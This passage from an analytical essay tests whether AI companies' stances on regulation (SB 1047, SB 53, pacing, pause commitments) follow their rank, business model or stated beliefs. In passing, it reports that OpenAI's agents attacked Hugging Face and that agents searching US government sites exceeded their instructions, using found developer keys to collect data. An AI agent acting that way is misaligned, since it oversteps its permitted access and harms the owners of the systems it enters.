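The prediction held in ten cases and failed in nine, about what chance would produce. Leading developers favoured restraint in 8 of 12 cases and trailing developers in 5 of 7, so rank hardly helps predict a developer's stance. Without Anthropic, which accounts for seven of the 19 cases, leading developers favoured restraint in 4 of 8 and trailing developers in 2 of 4.

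The claim still fails under small changes in method. Meta counts as in front on SB 1047 because Llama 3.1-405B came within about a point of the lead in July 2024. Meta was about 7 points behind when it wrote its letter in June, and using that date would make the count 11 to 8. IBM was far behind throughout, opposed SB 1047 and signed the European code, so including it would add one case that fits the claim and one that doesn't.

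The individual predictions are narrower than this claim:

- **Freeze.** Strictly, this prediction applies only to limits that stop everyone where they stand, and none of the seven measures does that. Read loosely, as the claim in the last column, it has ten hits and nine misses.
- **Catch-up.** Read loosely, it is the reverse, with nine hits and ten misses. Strictly, it needs a rule that slows only whoever is in front, and SB 1047 comes closest. The refusals by OpenAI, Google and Meta are hits and Anthropic's support is a miss. Musk's support doesn't count, because the bill would have covered xAI too.
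- **Fixed-cost.** Most of the measures exempt small firms. The European chapters on transparency and copyright cover developers of every size, and there Google's signature and xAI's refusal are hits, while Meta's refusal and Mistral's signature are misses. OpenAI and Anthropic were too hard to place by size in 2025. Anthropic's own draft would be another hit if it really covers small firms.

The catch-up hypothesis's three correct predictions on SB 1047 are the best result here, but they don't show that companies took their positions because of rank. A company could oppose audits and penalties because they cost money, whatever its rank.

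### The cases that fit worst

OpenAI and Google were leading developers when they opposed SB 1047, which is hard to explain if leaders use regulation to protect their position. One possible explanation is the bill's $100 million threshold, which exempted nearly all start-ups. On this reasoning, large developers had no commercial reason to support the bill, because its fixed compliance costs would not have burdened their smaller rivals. Most of the market leaders lobbied against the bill, which investors and start-up founders had to account for when they called it a gift to those leaders.

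OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because states should leave frontier safety to the federal government. That is hard to accept as the whole reason, because it supported New York's RAISE Act 16 months later. By then California had a similar law, so the RAISE Act added little, and its final version was much less demanding than SB 1047. Praising a law at its signing also takes little commitment from a company. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was using his own money to help fund a political group that opposed the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, in his campaign for Congress.

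Neither rank theory fits Anthropic's record well. Anthropic asked for compulsory testing in 2023, when it was almost 7 points behind the leader. In 2025, when it was 5 to 7 points behind, it opposed the ban on state laws, signed the European code and backed SB 53. In 2026, after reaching the front, it asked for stricter rules. A wish to slow the leader could explain the earlier positions but not the 2026 requests, while a wish to lock in a lead could explain only the 2026 requests. A single motive, whether belief in the danger or a business built on a reputation for safety, explains all seven stances more simply.

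### Does the threshold catch its supporters?

A developer could support a threshold because its own models fall below it. This suspicion became more serious on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The number was "considerably less" in many cases (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training.

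Most of SB 53's duties apply separately to each model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report for each new model above this threshold and report serious incidents involving it. For models below the threshold, the state only encourages developers to report incidents. By Kaplan's figures, most of the 2026 Claude models therefore fell outside the main duties of a law that Anthropic had campaigned for. xAI's Grok 3 was probably well above the threshold.

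Anthropic is probably not entirely exempt from SB 53. Training a single model above the law's compute threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and a commenter on backslashN's post thinks that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, may have crossed it. Anthropic already publishes safety reports on its models, so the law changes little for it whether or not it is covered. Its support for SB 53 is therefore weak evidence that it gave anything up, but it doesn't show that Anthropic chose the threshold to escape the law, since the number came from Biden's 2023 executive order.

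Anthropic's own proposals are mixed evidence on whether it was trying to keep its models outside the law. In July 2024 it asked California to let an agency raise the SB 1047 threshold over time, but didn't ask for a power to lower it. As training became more efficient, such a rule would have covered fewer and fewer capable models. But the October 2026 draft set the threshold at 10^25, a tenth of the California figure. Unless "considerably less" means less than a tenth, that threshold would cover the Claude models that SB 53 misses, and a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose it.

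Sacks still thinks the lower threshold of 10^25 operations is far too low. He puts leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. But that figure is a poor guide to what a frontier model needs, since Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of that much computation. Newsom's 2024 warning that a rule based on size could miss dangerous models looks stronger now, although he later signed a law with the same computing threshold as the bill he had objected to.

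The problem will grow. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, barely above Anthropic's lower line. backslashN goes further, concluding that treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may already be too late.

Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a given milestone. The limit would apply to any developer whose model predicted text very well, however little computation it had used, so OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be among the first it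 restrained. But it would not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. It would also be voluntary, and the Seoul commitments suggest that a developer's promise may not reveal much.

### What would settle the matter

A rule would have to predict at least 14 of the 19 stances correctly before luck became an unlikely explanation. Random guessing would do that well about 3 percent of the time. This calculation treats the stances as independent, but they aren't, because six developers supplied all 19 and a company that backs one disclosure law will usually back the next. If rank predicted stances correctly 70 percent of the time, a study would need around 40 independent stances to have a good chance of detecting it.

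The count also leaves out companies that took no public position, and some may have stayed silent deliberately. A developer can let a trade association oppose a bill on its behalf, as several associations did with SB 53, and keep its own name off the letter. Lobbying records and internal emails released in court cases would show what companies wanted privately.

More bills like these wouldn't test the freeze prediction, because they require plans, reports and tests. Testing it would take a bill that stopped every developer at its present level, and written positions from developers far apart in rank before anyone knew whether it would pass. Testing the catch-up prediction would take a rule that binds only the best one or two models. That prediction would fail if the makers of those models supported the rule while the developers behind them opposed it. Amodei's November outline is close to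 such a rule, since it covers only companies at or near the frontier and ties further training to better safeguards. If Congress turns it into a bill, Google, Meta and xAI will have to decide whether they want the two leaders held back on those terms.

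## Do positions hold when rank or cost changes?

Companies that differ in rank also differ in many other ways, so a count of their stances can't isolate the effect of rank. Following one developer over several years avoids part of this problem, because its leaders and business change more slowly than its rank. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all changed rank since 2023. The rank-change prediction fails for any of them whose stance stayed the same after a change in rank, or shifted without one.

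### Three developers since 2023

| Developer and date | Rank | Position | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Clear lead | A licensing agency | Starting point |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | About level with Anthropic | Against SB 1047; federal rules instead | Rivals had caught up |
| OpenAI, March–May 2025 | In front, with Google close | Relief from state laws; no approval before release | New president |
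| OpenAI, September 2026 | About level with Anthropic | Pacing | Its agents had attacked other companies |
| Anthropic, July 2023 | Almost 7 points behind | Compulsory tests | Starting point |
| Anthropic, July 2024 | About level with OpenAI | A weaker SB 1047 | It had caught up |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | About 7 points behind | A disclosure law | Rivals had passed it; new president |
| Anthropic, June–November 2026 | At or near the top | Tests with a veto, then pacing | It was back in front; Mythos; the attack by OpenAI's agents |
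| Google, June 2023 | Behind | No new AI regulator | Starting point |
| Google, mid-2025 | About level with OpenAI | A ban on state AI laws | It had caught up; new president |
| Google, September 2026 | Close behind | Agreement with pacing in general | The same attack |

OpenAI turned away from licensing in two steps. In August 2024, while Biden was president, it opposed SB 1047 but still said that the federal government should regulate frontier models. By March 2025, with Trump back in office, it had stopped asking for binding federal rules. Its submission for the AI Action Plan proposed that developers cooperate with the federal government voluntarily and get relief from state laws in return. In May, Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", although he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023.

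The change of president can explain only the second step. OpenAI's shrinking lead might explain both, since a developer may well become less willing to slow down as its lead shrinks, and the 2025 submission emphasized Chinese competition. Neither change explains why Altman returned to restraint and endorsed pacing in September 2026, when OpenAI's lead was no larger and Trump was still president and still opposed pacing.

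Anthropic reached the front of AI development twice, and its position on regulation moved in opposite directions. In 2024 it asked California to drop most of the state's power to act before harm occurred. In 2026 it asked for the government to have the power to block models. Neither the idea that leading makes a company want stricter rules nor the idea that it makes a company want looser ones explains both requests. The comparison is rough, because in 2024 Anthropic was reacting to a particular bill.

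Trump's return to office changed Anthropic's position less than OpenAI's. Anthropic settled for disclosure laws in 2025, partly because Amodei thought nothing stronger was possible. But three weeks after the inauguration, when Anthropic trailed OpenAI, it responded to the Paris summit by calling for "greater focus and urgency" on several subjects, including AI's risks. It also wanted democracies to keep the lead in AI, so it was not asking for a halt.

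Google went from well behind the leader to level with it, but its stance stayed much the same. It preferred regulation by existing agencies in 2023 and a single national framework in 2025. This is the clearest failure of the prediction that positions change with rank. Hassabis has long sounded more worried than Google's lobbyists. He signed the extinction warning in 2023, and at Davos in January 2026 he said he would probably support a pause if every company and country joined. His agreement with Amodei in September was therefore a smaller change for him than for Google.

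New evidence about risk best explains the shifts of 2026. Although the companies ranked differently, their leaders endorsed a slower pace on the same day, after AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The change had started by June, when Amodei wrote that it was encouraging to see Anthropic's peers "come around to the same positions". He wrote this before the attack but after Mythos had shown how well a model could hack.

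OpenAI needed to repair its systems after the attack, and it may also have wanted everyone to slow down so that rivals wouldn't gain ground in the meantime.

### Lobbying and political money

Asking for a law carries little risk when it is unlikely to pass soon. In late September 2026, Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), so the executives who had just called for pacing ran little risk of getting a federal law. The risk was higher by 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing.

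Companies' private actions while lawmakers are drafting a law are better evidence. TIME's Billy Perrigo reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften the AI Act, citing documents from 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In a September 2022 white paper, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and it objected to proposals that would have put general-purpose models in the high-risk class by default. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left general-purpose models out of that class, though it added separate duties for their developers. Other companies asked for the same thing, so OpenAI's influence is hard to measure.

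This lobbying doesn't strictly contradict Altman's request for licences, because he wanted to license only systems far more capable than GPT-3. His behaviour in May 2023 is harder to excuse. Eight days after he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat two days later.

Since 2025 AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on American elections. Leading the Future, the group that opposed Alex Bores in New York, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national framework in place of state laws. Meta planned to spend $65 million in 2026 on its own campaign against state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action,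 which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The other two campaigns' combined total was more than eight times Anthropic's contribution, though Public First Action also sought other donors.

Meta was already funding opposition to AI regulation before Trump returned to office. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reported at the time that the company had put over $85 million into the American Edge Project, whose advertisements described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". Some of that money probably paid for the group's earlier campaign against antitrust bills. Meta paid to oppose binding rules both when it was near the lead and after it had fallen well behind.

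These sums show that the companies meant what they said about these laws. The spending is poor evidence of sacrifice, because a company that expects to profit from a law's passage or defeat has a financial reason to spend money on that result.

### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was well behind OpenAI. The policy set stricter safety standards for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised that if it could not meet the standards its models required, it would stop training more capable ones until it could. The promise had an exception for extreme emergencies, and some of the people who developed such policies hoped mainly that they would prepare the way for regulation, but the promise did not depend on other developers also stopping.

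Anthropic revised the policy several times. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it replaced the promise itself with what Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes as published goals on which the company grades itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

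TIME also reported that the new policy keeps a promise to delay development, but only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This makes Anthropic's restraint depend explicitly on its rank, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But close races are the most dangerous in that model, and a company that is level with its rival can say that the condition doesn't apply. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

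Anthropic was behind the leading developers when it narrowed its security standard and about level with them when it dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. Both changes came as the commitments were becoming harder to keep. In 2023 no model was near the higher danger levels, so making them required almost no sacrifice.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy would have required stronger protections for a model that crossed such a threshold, and would have required the company to stop if it couldn't provide them. A few weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next training run to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. This voluntary delay was close to what the old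 policy might have required.

### After the September calls

David Sacks had left his White House post in March 2026 but still chaired the president's council of science advisers when Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown. He told them to do so, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He wrote that they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He rejected their request for antitrust relief, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and any approval process that replaced product liability.

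Sacks thought the danger was exaggerated and told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In a Bloomberg interview summarised by the Chinese news site ifeng, he said the companies seemed to be bargaining over safety that they already owed the public, but he accepted transparency standards and audits by properly independent firms.

His challenge is a fair test of the companies' sincerity, and their conduct over the next eleven weeks was mixed. Two months after the leaders asked to go slower, customers had much stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 58 days after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Fable 5.2 scored 5 points above the best score of late October, a gain equal to about four months of progress at the average rate since September 2024. But both companies had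 probably begun work on these models before September, and pacing as Amodei defined it doesn't mean withholding finished models.

OpenAI also stopped training twice. It first stopped in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, and again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, agents used developer keys they had found to collect Department of Education data, which turned out to be public. Condon reports that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. OpenAI lost training time, but a company whose agents keep misbehaving has to fix them anyway, and even Huang thinks a developer should stop when its own product is unsafe.

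The two companies also made different decisions about going public. OpenAI postponed its offering on the day of Amodei's essay (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and moved the date to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

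Postponing a public offering is a weak test of either company's position, because it doesn't slow model development, and OpenAI might have got a poor price so soon after the attack. Going public matters more for later decisions, because shareholders may object to delaying models.

Investors didn't regard Anthropic's first training delay as a disaster. Anthropic announced the six-week delay eleven days after its stock market debut, and its shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The delay may not have caused the rise, because there were also rumours that weekend of a breakthrough against encryption.

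Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the average rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, the delay costs

(6 / 52) × 14 ≈ 1.6 points,

or about 3 points if progress is now twice as fast. Differences of up to about 3 points are within the index's margin of error, so Anthropic could fall six weeks behind OpenAI without anyone being able to tell from the scores.

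Some of Anthropic's other steps may be more expensive. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. At the $400,000 a year Karpf mentions for entry-level jobs, 100 people cost $40 million annually, twice the company's gift to Public First Action. These staff would otherwise be building the next model. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which delayed some launches. It reports fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but it would need to do that to protect its business even if it had no concern about catastrophe.

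The company may have taken the steps partly out of concern for its reputation. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that the company was not a safe laboratory.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

Developers reply to Sacks that if one company slows down alone, it only changes who leads. Kaplan gave this reason for dropping the promise to pause. Roussel and colleagues' model mostly supports him when two rivals are level, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in November. In the model, if both race, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one pauses alone, its chance of winning falls to 18 percent, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12 percent.

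The reply is much weaker against short delays. In the model, a developer that pauses stays careful for the whole race, whereas a company that waits six weeks can start again and may still be level with its rivals. The reply also suits any company that would rather not slow down, whatever its reasons. A company that offered it sincerely could publish the terms on which it would stop, including which rivals must also stop and what evidence it would accept that they had done so.

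Such an offer could lead to antitrust claims. On 18 September, less than a week after Sacks mocked the request for an antitrust waiver, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they argue the executives' statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

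American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit their output, and safety is a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society barred its members from competitive bidding because it believed price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses.

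The subscribers still have to prove that an agreement exists. Executives who praise the same essay in public haven't necessarily made one, so the suit may well fail. But a pact that could slow the race, with dates, limits and inspections, would be the proof the subscribers may lack. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" for this reason.

The law allows each company to slow down by its own decision, and Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin its safety work. Companies may also jointly ask the government for binding rules, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to that. Sacks was therefore right that a developer can act without a waiver, but wrong to suggest that rivals can safely "agree" to stop.

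### What would count as costly restraint

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. One fairly convincing early example is that Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI then won most of the consumer market. Anthropic couldn't have known how much it was giving up, but it did leave rivals free to release a product first.

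A company's action is good evidence of restraint if rivals can gain from it, outsiders can confirm it, and it does more than fix the company's own product. The table applies these conditions to the main cases.

| Act | Can rivals gain? | Can outsiders confirm it? | More than a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Claude private, 2022 | Yes | Only afterwards | Yes |
| OpenAI stops training, July and September 2026 | Yes | Hardly; OpenAI decides when to resume | No |
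| OpenAI postpones its share offering, September 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | Yes, by about 1.6 points | Partly, through evaluators inside the company | Partly; no incident caused it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research | A little | Partly, in the same way | Yes |

The evaluators are only a partial answer. Karpf asks who would pay them and cites the objection that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Sacks, who agrees with Karpf on little else, also questioned METR's independence.

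A much clearer case would be a developer that finishes a model better than anything its rivals sell, lets independent evaluators confirm this, and then neither releases the model nor uses it for research while its rivals carry on. It would have to wait long enough to lose its lead. At the average rate of progress, it takes over 11 weeks to open a gap of more than 3 points on Epoch AI's index, which is enough to exceed the margin of error. A trailing developer such as Google or Meta would do the equivalent by holding back its own next model while the leader waits, giving up a chance to catch up.

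Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January 2027. A six-week extension would bring the total delay to 12 weeks. If OpenAI had a better model on sale by then and Anthropic's evaluators confirmed that training hadn't started, that would be strong evidence that Anthropic's position holds when it falls behind.

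## Market position, business model or conviction?

If Anthropic kept its stance after falling behind, its market position could no longer explain that stance. The explanation could be conviction or its business model, since a company that sells AI to banks and hospitals can profit from a reputation for caution.

Each explanation is useful only if evidence could disprove it. If market position decides a developer's stance, the stance should change when the position does, and developers in the same position should agree about the same rule. If the business model decides it, a company should oppose rules that threaten its main income, whether that comes from access to closed models, advertising, chips or investments. A company that publishes open weights should oppose rules that threaten their release. The business-model explanation fails if either the business or the stance changes without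 the other. If conviction decides it, a developer's leaders should act on beliefs about risk that they stated before they had money at stake.

The timing matters because people's interests can change their beliefs without anyone lying. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident and asked them to guess what the judge had awarded. The two sides' guesses were about $18,600 apart when students knew which side they would represent before reading the file, and about $6,900 apart when they learned it only afterward.

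### Meta closes its best models

Meta changed its release policy while the same man ran the company, which makes it a good test of the business explanation.

| Date | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights for approved researchers; no commercial use |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Free to download and sell products with; companies with over 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta; no training of other language models on its answers |
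| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Same limit on large companies; users could train other models on its answers |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Same limit on large companies; no licence for companies based in the EU |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Weights kept private |

Meta calls the Llama models open source, but Yew and Judge note in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that others dispute the label. When it released Muse Spark, Meta said it planned to open later versions. In December 2026, however, the best American open-weight model came from Amazon.

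Meta does not seem to have opposed binding rules mainly to protect open weights. If it had, its opposition should have weakened after April 2026, but Zuckerberg rejected the slowdown that September. Meta's rank among developers doesn't explain its opposition either, since it opposed limits both when it was near the lead and when it was far behind.

Advertising could still explain Meta's stance. It brought in about 98 percent of the company's revenue in 2024, and the sooner AI helps sell more advertisements, the more Meta gains from it. Conviction could explain it too. In July 2017, more than five years before the first LLaMA, Zuckerberg called doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". Facebook was already using AI to choose posts and advertisements, so he had some stake in the debate, but none in open weights.

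### Nvidia, Microsoft and Google

Nvidia leads the market for AI chips, but it sells to all the main American developers, so it doesn't need any particular one to win. Data-centre products brought in $115 billion of its $130 billion revenue in the year to January 2025. A slowdown in AI development would affect Nvidia differently from a company that sells access to models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in September 2026 Amodei argued that companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving. Anthropic could therefore keep selling its existing models, while Nvidia would still sell chips to run them but would probably lose orders for the next training clusters. Huang's opposition is what one would expect given Nvidia's business, and the voluntary accord he signed that month didn't restrict chip sales.

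Microsoft fits this pattern less well. It also rents computing power to AI developers, yet it proposed licences in 2023, and its chief executive endorsed a slowdown in 2026. Its stake in OpenAI might explain this, as might the hope that licensing would bring customers to its data centres. But a company of Microsoft's size has so many interests that one of them will fit almost anything it does, so the business explanation can be tested only if someone names the interest in advance.

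Google's record doesn't fit the theory that closed developers want licensing in order to hold back open rivals. In May 2023 a leaked memo by a Google engineer, *We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI*, warned that open-source developers were catching up fast. A month later Google argued against a new AI regulator, when it could have asked for licences that those developers would have struggled to get. Google earned about three-quarters of its revenue from advertising and was already fighting antitrust suits over search and advertising, so it may not have wanted another regulator. That would put it in the same group as Meta, except that Google signed the European code of practice in 2025 and Meta refused.

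### Beliefs with dates on them

Anthropic's founders meet the timing condition fairly well. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah were at Google in June 2016 when they and four co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described how AI systems might cause accidents by pursuing badly specified goals. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and had no product on sale until 2023. In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should measure what AI systems can do. These papers show early concern about risk and some wish for public oversight, but not that the founders already wanted compulsory tests or a slower pace.

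Sam Altman stated his beliefs just as early, but they predict his company's conduct less well. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and that governments should regulate it. The licensing he called for in 2023 and the pacing he endorsed in 2026 fit that view, but OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and his 2025 warning against requiring approval before release don't. OpenAI mainly sold access to closed models throughout, so its business model doesn't explain the changes either.

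At Google, the people who believed early on that AI was dangerous weren't in charge. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Google bought DeepMind in 2014 but later lobbied against SB 1047.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, signed it, according to the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Z.ai trailed the American leaders and published the weights of its main models, so its market position and business model both gave him reason to refuse. Signing required little sacrifice from him, though, and Z.ai continued to develop AI.

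| Case | Rank | Business model | Earlier beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta opposes limits, 2024–2026 | Fails | Open weights fail; advertising fits | Fit |
| Nvidia opposes a slowdown, 2026 | Doesn't apply | Fits | None on record |
| Google resists a new regulator, 2023 | Fits, since it was behind | Closed access fails; advertising may fit | Fail for DeepMind's founders |
| Anthropic asks for compulsory tests, 2023 and 2026 | Fails | Fits, if caution attracts customers | Fit |
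| OpenAI asks for licences, then opposes them, then backs pacing | Fits in part | Fails | Fail for 2024–2025 |
| Z.ai's chief executive signs a call for a ban, 2025 | Fails | Fails | None on record |

Rank does worst. Business model and conviction are harder to separate, because at both Meta and Anthropic they point the same way.

### The employees' letter

People who work for the same company share its rank and its business model, so disagreements among them must have other causes. This makes the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026) useful evidence. In it, employees of AI companies wrote that automated AI research might soon speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to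 support an international effort to develop those means.

The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). They also left open what would trigger a slowdown and who would enforce it. This let people with quite different views sign, and The Decoder observes that they disagree with each other.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first evening, later 1,171, and more than 1,200 by 30 July. Signatories had to prove where they worked with a company email address or a document. The table uses the first evening's count by employer, from a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). For the last column, Andrew Trask divided slightly later totals by the number of staff on LinkedIn, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

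| Employer | Signatories | Share of all signatories | Share of the employer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not calculated |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Not calculated |

The staff percentages are rough. Trask divided the number of Google signatories by DeepMind's staff alone, although at least one signatory worked in Google's cloud business. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, puts the share of Anthropic staff who signed at about one in four, which would imply about 2,100 employees rather than the 5,567 on LinkedIn.

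According to Trask's figures, Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's. The two companies sell much the same thing and were about equal in capability by September, so neither capability nor business model explains the difference. Stronger conviction among Anthropic's staff might explain it, but so might encouragement from the company's leaders. Amodei and several co-founders signed, and the company endorsed the letter. The Future of Life Institute counted six signers from Anthropic, four from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind on its October 2025 statement, none of them corporate leaders. That statement called for a ban, which is a much bigger request, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the three companies had similar numbers of signers when no leaders signed, and it would be a mistake to treat the 533 signatures as independent opinions.

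OpenAI's signatures have a similar weakness. Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A sceptic on Hacker News, cited by 虎嗅网, asked whether the leading companies wanted to change the rules because Kimi K3 and other open models were catching up. The timing fits this explanation, but the letter also came a week after the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Rivalry with open models also can't explain why Meta's chief scientist signed, since Meta was behind and had just spoken up for open weights.

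Shengjia Zhao, whom Zuckerberg had recruited from OpenAI and made chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory in July 2025, signed the letter. Both the letter and Fortune (2026) listed him as chief scientist a year later. Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk, also signed. Zhao wrote that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". The same day, Zuckerberg published his case against tightly controlled development in the Wall Street Journal.

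The two men may have disagreed less than this suggests. Zhao was commenting in a personal capacity, and someone can want a brake on AI development without wanting anyone to use it yet. But Meta's position that September was Zuckerberg's, as one would expect, since he controls most of the shareholder votes. As long as he can overrule Meta's researchers, the number of them who are worried won't predict the company's stance.

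### Who joins and who leaves

A company's staff can hold unusual beliefs without the company having changed anyone's mind. Suppose that one AI researcher in five is very worried about catastrophe, and that worried researchers are three times as likely as others to join a particular company. The worried share of its staff will then be

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 43 percent,

more than twice the share in the profession.

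Several careers suggest that this happens. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, three of whom signed the 2026 letter: Amodei and Olah from Anthropic, and John Schulman from the start-up Thinking Machines. Schulman had previously worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, so his concern lasted through three employers of very different rank. Jan Leike, who also signed, left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month.

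People also leave because they are worried. Jacob Coxon was on the list in July as an Anthropic employee. By September he had left and was accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". If the most worried people quit, those who remain will tend to think their company can build the technology safely.

That second belief is the convenient one for Anthropic's employees, who gain little from thinking that AI is dangerous but a good deal from also thinking that Anthropic should build it anyway. At Meta the convenient belief is that wide access makes AI safe, and at Nvidia that speed and safety don't conflict. Amodei's fear of AI may well be older than his stake in it, while his view that a full halt is undesirable formed, or at least strengthened, after he began running a company.

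### Research on industry influence

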